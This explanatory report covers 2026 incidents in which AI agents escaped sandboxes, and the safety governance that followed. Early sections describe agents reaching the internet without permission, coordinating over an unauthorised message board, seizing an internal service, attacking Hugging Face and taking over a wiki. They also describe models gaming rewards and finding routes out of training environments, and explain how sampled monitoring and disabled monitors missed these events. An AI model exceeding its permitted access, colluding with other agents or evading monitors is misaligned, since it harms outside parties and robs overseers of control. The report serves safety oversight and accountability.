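OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to the cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop the test, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed an internal service, security staff found that the agents had taken control of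 it. The staff repaired the service and tightened access to it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back online the next day.

The managers who handled the July alarm did not realise that the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen signs of it in May. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises these gaps in monitoring and governance. OpenAI's remedies address the same gaps and include clearer rules on when staff must report a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop or restart a run. The two accounts that OpenAI published on 26 August differ on how serious the lapse was. In the blog post, OpenAI writes that early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it writes "could have".

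### Anthropic's single layer of defence

Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it relied largely on one safeguard during these tests, the configuration of the test environment. When that configuration was wrong, nothing else kept the models off the internet. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally it only ran automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards. Each run in the four incidents involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had time to help.

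A company that reviews only a sample of its records can easily miss rare events. The four incidents consisted of seven runs, and reviewing a random 10 percent of records would leave about a 48 percent chance of missing all seven (0.9⁷). The earliest incident happened in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

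### Accidental training on chains of thought

Chain-of-thought monitoring works only if models write down what they are planning. If training rewards or penalises the written reasoning, a model may learn to leave out anything incriminating. Anthropic works hard to avoid such training, but in spring 2026 it found that several configuration errors had introduced it into a fraction of its training runs. OpenAI made a similar mistake with several released GPT-5 models and found no clear evidence of harm, according to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post on a community website.

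These errors happened even though leaving the reasoning out of training is cheap and both companies had already decided to do it. Anthropic had accumulated so much messy code that it could no longer carry out that decision reliably. In April it froze all changes to its training environments (the tasks on which models practise) for about a month while engineers rebuilt the system. They flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for faults, including broken tasks and ones that rewarded cheating. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms.

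### Why the safeguards were not running

Developers deliberately remove some safeguards for testing, because they can't measure how well a model attacks software if it refuses to try. They need that measurement to decide what protection the public version requires. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, who suggested that running models with "cyber safeguards off" may have contributed to some of the incidents.

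The purpose of the tests explains why the filters were off, but not why the monitors were off too. A monitor that alerts staff when an agent reaches the internet doesn't make the agent worse at the test. An instruction to stay within bounds wouldn't have spoiled the measurement either, because OpenAI wanted to know whether the models could solve the tasks, not whether they could steal the answers. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to put such an instruction in every prompt.

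OpenAI could also have looked for impossible tasks with little effort. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. The test's creators had suspected that some tasks were impossible. Dropping all 198 would have made the test less useful for measuring the strongest models, but OpenAI could have watched the agents more closely on those tasks.

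Incomplete coverage better explains the missing monitors. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had concentrated them on the activities it considered most dangerous, which were the internal use of its best models and its most advanced training runs. Cost may have played a part, but OpenAI's misjudgment of the danger seems to have mattered more. The new monitoring system needs about 20 percent as much computing as the model activity it monitors, so monitoring a $1 million test costs roughly $200,000. But OpenAI was already paying for monitors on many other activities, and it required them for these tests within a month of discovering the breach.

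Monitoring helped where people used it. OpenAI reported in July that it had given a long-running model to its staff for limited, monitored use and had seen unwanted behaviour that its earlier tests had missed. It paused access, improved the safeguards and then restored access. According to OpenAI's account of incidents at outside testers, when its models misbehaved in a test at the UK AI Security Institute, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour of detection.

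Unclear responsibility was part of the problem at OpenAI, where the team that saw the first signs was not the team that handled the alarms. In Anthropic's case, the partner built the environment and Anthropic supplied the model, but neither checked that the environment was sealed.

The evidence for haste is stronger at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic was creating training environments "faster than our systems could vet them". OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had seized an internal service, which looks hasty in hindsight, but the staff may have believed they had fixed the problem.

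### What the companies adopted afterwards

OpenAI began stopping the tests when it discovered the breach and shut down the main model involved within days. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. By 18 August, OpenAI required chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company gave no total cost for these changes but described "great cost and delays to frontier research".

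Anthropic paused outside organisations' cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own cybersecurity tests. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. During the pause it built a classifier that detects an attempt to escape from a test, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to live monitoring, verified isolation and solvable tasks. Both sets of tests were running again by 31 August, a month after Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents.

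### The September incident

On 20 September, another OpenAI model gained internet access without permission, this time during training. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI had by then acknowledged dozens of other incidents besides the attack on Hugging Face. The September incident was the first that the company had dated after its August reforms.

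Monitors noticed the problem within about 15 minutes, much faster than in July, when OpenAI took a week to discover the breach. But the response was much weaker than the detection. The system meant to end the run automatically did not work, and the model kept going for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). That is five times as long as the August rule gives staff to rule out a false alarm. 凤凰网's *OpenAI又停训了* (2026), a Chinese account, adds that the team was confused about whether the run had stopped. One of the systems for detecting this kind of activity had also excluded this training environment, so OpenAI had again left a gap in a safeguard it already had.

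OpenAI paused training of its most capable models a second time. On 23 October it announced that training had resumed with tighter security and no internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company had also used its strongest models to attack the new environments, and the models found new routes to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

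### Acting before harm and after it

Anthropic took some expensive precautions before it knew of any break-in. In February it discarded three days of training after noticing that a model was learning to game its rewards. In April its security team began strengthening defences across the company. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. This is good evidence that a developer's own interests can lead it to act before an accident.

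However, much of that effort protected assets that Anthropic would lose in an attack, such as its model weights and its customers' data. It largely did not cover outside tests, where a mistake was more likely to hurt strangers. The economic theory of own stake predicts this pattern, although Anthropic may also have believed that the tests were isolated.

OpenAI extended its monitoring to the tests only after a public accident, and it had several reasons for doing so. Fortune (2026) noted that both companies were reportedly preparing to go public. They were competing to look careful without slowing down so much that they lost customers. The Alabama attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The first pause had started about a month earlier, so the subpoena did not cause it, though OpenAI may have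 expected legal trouble.

A company faces less of this pressure when outsiders don't know about an incident. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki, where researchers later found about 17,000 posts. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters revealed it. The company then promised a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026).

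Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner called the company's first pause a positive sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautioned that the length and strength of such efforts would depend partly on market pressure. Learning from accidents also requires that they be small enough to recover from. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

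## Safety measures and promises that developers delayed, narrowed or dropped

OpenAI left its monitors off the 2026 cybersecurity tests mostly because it misjudged the danger. In other cases, a developer had a safety measure ready, or had publicly promised one, and then delayed, narrowed or dropped it. These decisions show more directly whether competition keeps safety measures out of use, because the companies usually gave reasons. In two of the cases the company itself referred to its rivals, while in the rest competition's role can only be inferred from the circumstances.

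### Fear of losing users or falling behind

By 2023 OpenAI had a method for watermarking the text that ChatGPT writes. A language model chooses each word, or part of a word, from several likely candidates. The watermark slightly changes these choices to form a pattern that readers don't notice but a detector can find. Seetharaman and Barnum (2024) reported in the Wall Street Journal's *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* that the method was 99.9 percent effective on long enough passages. OpenAI's tests had found no loss of quality.

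OpenAI would probably have lost customers by watermarking ChatGPT's output. In the company's survey, nearly 30 percent of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival product did not.

OpenAI gave other reasons in its blog post *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online*, which it updated after the article appeared. The watermark survived light paraphrasing, but users could remove it by translating the text or having another model reword it. OpenAI also worried that the watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language.

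These objections would apply even if OpenAI had no competitors. But Google's text watermark has similar weaknesses, and Google built it into its Gemini chatbot anyway. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri et al., 2024) compared the ratings of nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found that users liked the watermarked ones just as much. OpenAI did not release its watermark, possibly because ChatGPT had more users to lose. New laws on marking AI output have since made the choice less voluntary.

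On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped a promise that could have been far more expensive to keep. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of dangerous capability.

Anthropic's main justification was that the risk of catastrophe depends on what all frontier developers do. If one paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to the policy, as quoted by PC Gamer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

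Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it also created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a model that crossed a threshold could force a commercially devastating slowdown. Gallagher reports his account in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a critical article that draws on the work of the Midas Project, which tracks changes to companies' safety policies. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Still, a strict promise can make the tests that trigger it less reliable, because even honest staff will look harder for flaws in a reading of an ambiguous result that would cost the company months of sales than in one that would cost it nothing.

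In July 2024, 19 months before Anthropic dropped its promise, the policy researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that the investors and computing providers who pay for training would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns.

The company's argument is stronger for a long pause than for a short one, because a developer may lose its influence over the rest of the industry if it stops for a year but probably won't if it stops for a few weeks. In November 2026, Anthropic did voluntarily delay its next model.

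### Clauses that let developers match weaker rivals

Some safety frameworks let developers weaken their safeguards in response to a rival's behaviour. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

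Google's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that Google's own use of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Before version 3.0, Anthropic's policy had a footnote saying that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

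The reasoning behind these clauses is that a second unsafe system adds little danger once the first is available. This is plausible for some kinds of misuse, such as getting help with a weapon when another model already gives anyone the same help.

It is much less plausible for misalignment. Suppose each of two models has a 5 percent chance of escaping its developer's control, independently of the other. The chance that at least one escapes is 9.75 percent, so the second model nearly doubles the risk. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should in principle stop it from weakening its safeguards in such a case, but OpenAI itself would judge whether the condition was met.

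Under these clauses, one company's decision to relax a safeguard also gives a second company a reason to relax its own, which can then influence a third. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival would slow this process at OpenAI but not prevent it.

### Competing demands inside the company

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people, a problem it called superalignment. Its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over four years. Spread evenly, that would be 5 percent of the July 2023 amount each year. Because the amount was fixed, the promise would have become easier to keep as OpenAI's computing power grew. After a tenfold increase, the promised amount would be 2 percent of the total.

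Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to 20 percent and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team around the same time, ten months into the four years, and moved its work to other research groups.

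To keep the promise, OpenAI would have had to give up computing power that it could use to train new models and serve customers. Rivals made those uses more urgent, but no public document records OpenAI's leaders giving competition as their reason for refusing the requests. A company without rivals might also have put its paying customers first.

Outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI was keeping the promise, because it did not publish how much computing power it had or how much the team received. Publishing a schedule and a yearly figure would have taken almost no effort and let them see the shortfall earlier.

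### Rules that developers interpreted themselves

In the next three cases, the dispute was about what a company's own framework required. Complying would probably have been less of a burden than a long pause, and none of the companies cited its rivals. Gallagher infers that commercial pressure was responsible because, in her account, companies repeatedly put releasing a model ahead of commitments that conflicted with it.

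In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most advanced coding model and the first it classified as having High capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher reads OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as saying that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment as well as misuse. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

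OpenAI said in its defence that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It also said it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Even if OpenAI had originally intended its reading, a safeguard that depends on an ability nobody can measure well may never come into force. No independent body could settle the dispute before the release. OpenAI later required monitoring of its most capable models during training and testing, but only after the break-ins that summer.

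On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends more time reasoning before it answers. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any evaluations of the updated Deep Think. A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, the spokesperson said that Google had done further evaluations and found no reason to hold the model back. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, a document that describes a model and its test results. Gallagher takes this as a sign that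 the updated Deep Think was already running on the new model.

The higher score does not prove that the underlying model changed, because extra reasoning time alone can raise a score considerably. Even if that explains the gain, Google's promise still required new evaluations, because it covers large gains in performance from any source. If Google did run them, its failure was in disclosing the results, which it could have published on the first day with little effort.

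xAI's rule was the clearest of the three. Its framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models say things they don't believe when they are under pressure to lie. One week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. xAI's explanation was that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit did not apply. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do.

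xAI could have exempted coding models when it wrote the framework, at no cost except some criticism. That it did not do so suggests careless drafting or an exception invented afterwards, and an outsider cannot tell which. The company later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 percent. The limit may have led xAI to train that model to be more honest, or the company may have chosen a limit that its main models would meet anyway.

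A technique that required fewer resources would have made little difference in these cases. Each developer wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged its own compliance, so the only consequence of making an exception was some bad publicity.

### Protection that a company cannot build alone

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), defined five levels of security against the theft of a model's weights. The highest is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The RAND team concluded that this level was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

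A major drawback of strong security is that it slows research. Keeping a model's weights on isolated computers and letting only a few people use them slows down the engineers who work with the model every day. This gives a developer in a close race a reason to avoid such measures, but the lack of a complete security solution would be an obstacle even without a race.

The security standard that Anthropic first applied in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, was meant to protect against criminals and most other attackers, but not states that target the company specifically. Earlier that month, Anthropic had narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders as well. Leaving out the attackers who are hardest to stop makes the promise easier to keep, though it may also be more honest than claiming to stop them.

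Anthropic has since taken further security steps, which Parekh (2026) lists in *AI*. They include setting up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues, many of them with its own models. It is not publicly known whether these defences would stop a determined state. Governance sceptics can cite this case in favour of more technical research, since part of the necessary technology is missing. But if RAND is right that companies need help from security agencies, research will not be enough without government help.

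### The September 2026 statements on pace

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development. The same week, OpenAI argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must determine the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Anthropic didn't propose to act alone either. According to a summary by Fudan University, its report warned that a pause by a single developer would accomplish much less, because competitors would move ahead.

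The heads of four leading developers endorsed a slower pace on 12 September, within nine hours of each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had changed his view because AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reported that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind then expressed support.

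The table shows what each developer offered, including related proposals from that summer and the following days.

| Developer | Offered to do alone | Proposed doing with rivals or governments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among democracies; agreements with authoritarian states |
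| OpenAI | Give evaluators the same access; not go public in 2026, to concentrate on safety work | A voluntary pause coordinated with rivals; federal safety standards |
| SpaceXAI | No specific measure | Testing of each developer's models by its rivals, including Chinese ones |
| Google DeepMind | No specific measure | Testing by a US-led standards body |

That day, none of them offered to slow down by a stated amount without the others. Amodei argued that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects would overtake them. He also wrote that some forms of coordination between companies were legally difficult and needed government support.

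Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes his view that measures such as monitoring "have significant costs" and that progress should be slower than it could be. He thought the trade-off was well worth it.

Opening companies to evaluators could make a later agreement on limits possible, though it does not itself slow the companies down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it harder to restrain themselves when they cannot see what their rivals are doing. Evaluators inside each company could confirm that it was keeping to the agreed limits.

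Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that evaluators cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves. She listed other requirements, including measurement standards and a duty to fix the problems evaluators find (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution said that as long as companies' promises remain vague, outside auditing is "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled".

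Other critics distrusted the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, the public would know they only wanted to shape regulation in their own favour. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few companies set the rules under an antitrust waiver.

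The statements also came less than two months before the US midterm elections, while members of Congress were demanding action on AI. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. If so, governance is part of the reason the companies made even their unilateral promises.

### What followed the statements

Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators, as it promised. He also reports that a White House accord on superintelligence advocated similar steps for the whole industry. OpenAI backed a bipartisan bill that would require frontier developers to admit outside evaluators. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing a standards body that would test models before release, but those talks began before the September statements.

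Agreement on speed was harder to reach. Ten days after the statements, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported that President Trump had repeated that he would not slow AI down. It also described the financial pressure on the companies, citing a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than $7 trillion will go into scaling AI over five years. OpenAI did pause training its most capable models that month, but it did so because one of them had gained internet access without permission.

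Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer slowing down alone. On 30 November, it announced that it would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. It wanted the time to protect its model weights better and improve alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

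Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Dozens of staff had already moved to safety and security work from the teams that make its models more capable, and the company is now moving more than 100 additional technical staff to that work. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

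A company that holds back a finished model for safety reasons loses sales, and staff who move to security stop improving the product. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" and noted that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

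Investors did not seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. They may have expected the delay to cost little, or customers to value the caution, but a few hours of trading is weak evidence for either explanation.

Anthropic's waiting period may slow AI only slightly. Amodei recommended that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help build its successors. Anthropic's own period is 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter of that. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (Reuters, 2026) took the shorter period as a sign of pressure from investors and the AI race. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called it inadequate. Over six generations of models, the waits would total only 84 days.

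The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated the effects with a model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives these median delays, which he describes as highly uncertain:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
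| 60 to 90-day wait, as proposed for the law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the same model, the six-week delay in pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. For the same reason, the delay probably shortens Anthropic's technical lead by less than six weeks. But the delay is mainly meant to give the company time to improve security and alignment, and the forecast does not measure those improvements.

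Amodei hopes that such measures will spread without a law. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and writes that rivals almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. His account is plausible, but he is an interested party. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in, which would mislead rivals about its importance. He also disputes Amodei's claim that Anthropic's record validates its strategy, arguing that the company only sometimes does the right thing when doing so is against its interests.

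OpenAI published its own essay that day, *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but did not announce a matching delay. Anthropic describes its new steps as experiments, so it can end them without breaking a promise. They are less dependable than the commitment it dropped in February, but they also avoid the pressure that Karnofsky described, because no test result automatically triggers a pause.

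## Safety researchers inside AI companies

Chief executives made the September promises, but many safeguards start with a few researchers far below them in the company. When no law requires a technique, its supporters on the staff can still build it into tools that other engineers already use, or run it themselves on their own share of the company's computing power. They can try to persuade managers that the danger it addresses is real. Those who would be hard to replace can bargain, because managers know they might quit. Supporters can also leave and criticise the company.

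Evan Hubinger of Anthropic tried to persuade his colleagues with a memo in 2025 and later published a version of it as *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thanked Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, among others, for comments and discussion, so the memo reached at least one of the company's leaders.

### A few people with a small budget

In *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research considers how much concerned staff could do at a company that mostly ignores them. He imagines an AI developer that occasionally talks about AI risk but does not take misalignment seriously, although ten of its employees do. Like many start-ups, the company lets people start work without asking permission, so the ten have some freedom. But they have little political capital and can continue only as long as leaving them alone is easier than firing them.

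Their safeguards therefore have to use little computing power. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3 percent of the company's total. The safeguards also have to require almost no work from anyone else, because the company will remove a measure that makes other people's jobs harder. A method can be complicated if the team handles all the complexity itself, which he thinks is possible for many AI control techniques.

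Shlegeris thought that ten thoughtful people could reduce the risk substantially, especially if outsiders developed methods they could import. He suggested that if a careless company were clearly in the lead, more careful companies behind it should perhaps prioritize safety research that the leader could use over reducing the risks from their own models.

A commenter who drew on experience at Google replied that there are "approximately zero useful things" that make nobody's work harder, since even getting information means bothering colleagues. The commenter made a partial exception for monitoring that checks records of the company's internal AI use afterwards. The same commenter guessed that the ten would get about 0.3 percent of the computing power, because ten people in a company of a thousand are 1 percent of the staff and a safety team would probably get less than its share. Another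 commenter, who had persuaded Shlegeris to use the higher figure, expected the ten to get more than their share, because some of what they want, such as monitoring internal use, is easy to justify for other reasons.

OpenAI's 2026 monitoring system uses about 20 percent as much computing as the activity it monitors. At that rate, a company that used 3 percent of its computing for monitoring could cover activity that uses 15 percent of it, while 0.3 percent could cover only 1.5 percent. The sceptical commenter still thought the smaller share was enough for useful work.

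Another reply described how a company might shut the ten out. Barriers between teams could keep them away from the risky work, so they would need someone on each team to do the checking for them. Managers could conclude that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble, and stop hiring them. If AI did most of the work, a small trusted group could build the most advanced system in secret. Even a free safeguard would be useless then, because the people who wanted to run it would not know the system existed.

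By June 2026 Shlegeris was "less into this theory of change", he wrote on Redwood Research's blog. He now prefers to push companies to make larger sacrifices. Thinking like a company under pressure had made his proposals more practical, but he worried that it had also made him focus too much on making the best of weak influence. He sees direct negotiation as the cleanest way for staff to win larger concessions. A company has to concede more if more of its valuable employees press for safety, and those employees can choose sensible demands and check the results because they work there.

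### How some techniques came into routine use

Training on human feedback took the longest, about four and a half years. In June 2017 Paul Christiano of OpenAI, Jan Leike of DeepMind and four colleagues showed that people could teach simulated robots by repeatedly choosing the better of two short video clips. Christiano and others at OpenAI applied the method to language models in 2019. Leike moved to OpenAI in 2021 to lead its alignment research. By January 2022 the technique made a better product, and the company made the InstructGPT models the default for its paying customers.

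Anthropic adopted constitutional classifiers much faster. These are extra models that screen users' questions and the main model's answers for dangerous content, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published the method at the end of January 2025, and in May the company used it to protect Claude Opus 4. The published version added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. But the researchers could point to a company rule, which Shlegeris's ten would not have had. Anthropic's safety framework required stronger protection for a model that might help people build such weapons, and when tests could not rule this out for Opus 4, the researchers had a defence ready.

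Chain-of-thought monitoring had senior support at OpenAI. In March 2025 Bowen Baker, Leo Gao and colleagues there, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reported that one model could read another's reasoning and catch it cheating on programming tasks. OpenAI was using such monitoring widely by July 2026. It made the monitoring compulsory for its most capable models that August, but only after the attack on Hugging Face.

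More than one AI company now checks new models for misalignment before using them. In spring 2025, Sam Bowman proposed on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that developers build many largely independent defences to catch a misaligned model early, including audits of the model's inner workings and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic published an alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4 that May. A year later, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research wrote that risk reports commonly rely on such assessments. He objected that a model can start with mostly harmless motives and develop dangerous ones during use, after the assessment.

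These researchers all worked at companies whose leaders took at least some interest in the problem. Their success shows that insiders can get techniques adopted without a law requiring them, including fairly expensive ones, but it is weak evidence about a company as indifferent as the one Shlegeris imagined. We also don't know how often insiders succeed, because developers do not publish lists of the safeguards that their safety teams proposed and managers rejected.

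### Disbanded teams

OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in May 2024 without having given it the computing power it had promised. It disbanded its AGI Readiness team that October and its mission alignment team in February 2026. The AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI, and the mission alignment team explained the company's mission to staff and the public. Closing these last two teams removed people who could argue for caution but probably interrupted little work on safety techniques.

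Superalignment was a technical team, so its closure was a more direct loss, but some of its work continued. Baker and Gao had both helped write the team's best-known paper, on whether weak models can supervise stronger ones, and they published their monitoring results ten months after the team closed. Leike went to Anthropic to do alignment research. When a company breaks up a team, the members can still use their knowledge if they find another place to do so, but they lose a budget and a manager whose job is to defend their work.

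### Resignations

Several people left AI companies in the same week of February 2026, including Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team (Future Humanism, 2026). He wrote in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril", according to Intelligibberish's *AI Safety Researchers Are Fleeing the Labs They Built* (2026). By then, his classifiers were part of Anthropic's products and did not depend on his staying. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because of its advertising strategy, fearing that ChatGPT could use what people had confided in it to manipulate them. Two co-founders left xAI within 24 hours of each other. Future Humanism describes all of them as people whose job was to keep AI safe, which overstates how many safety researchers left.

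Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew much more attention. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and concluded that neither company was acting responsibly. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) reports Coxon's view that people at Anthropic know the dangers well but are caught up in a race to be first, believing that no rival would be as responsible as they are.

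Two senior researchers who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported parts of his account. Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He also said that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

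Coxon's main objection was to the race itself, which a small team cannot stop by running a monitor. Benton (2026) draws a similar conclusion from his time at Anthropic in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. He writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Many of the safety researchers he knows feel trapped, because less conscientious people will take their company's place if it stops, but they may take part in enormous harm if it continues. Benton left for METR, hoping to change the companies' incentives by showing that independent checks are possible. He expects that the technical tools for managing the pace of AI can be built, but thinks political will and protection from antitrust law are missing.

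Staff who resign can attract attention they could not get from inside. Public interest in AI risk surged after Coxon's post, according to *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Within days, the heads of four developers endorsed a slower pace. Coxon may have influenced their timing, but Amodei gave other reasons for his change of mind, including the attack on Hugging Face.

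### Letters and collective bargaining

Staff can press for change together without leaving. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and Nolan later reported more than 1,300 signatures. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

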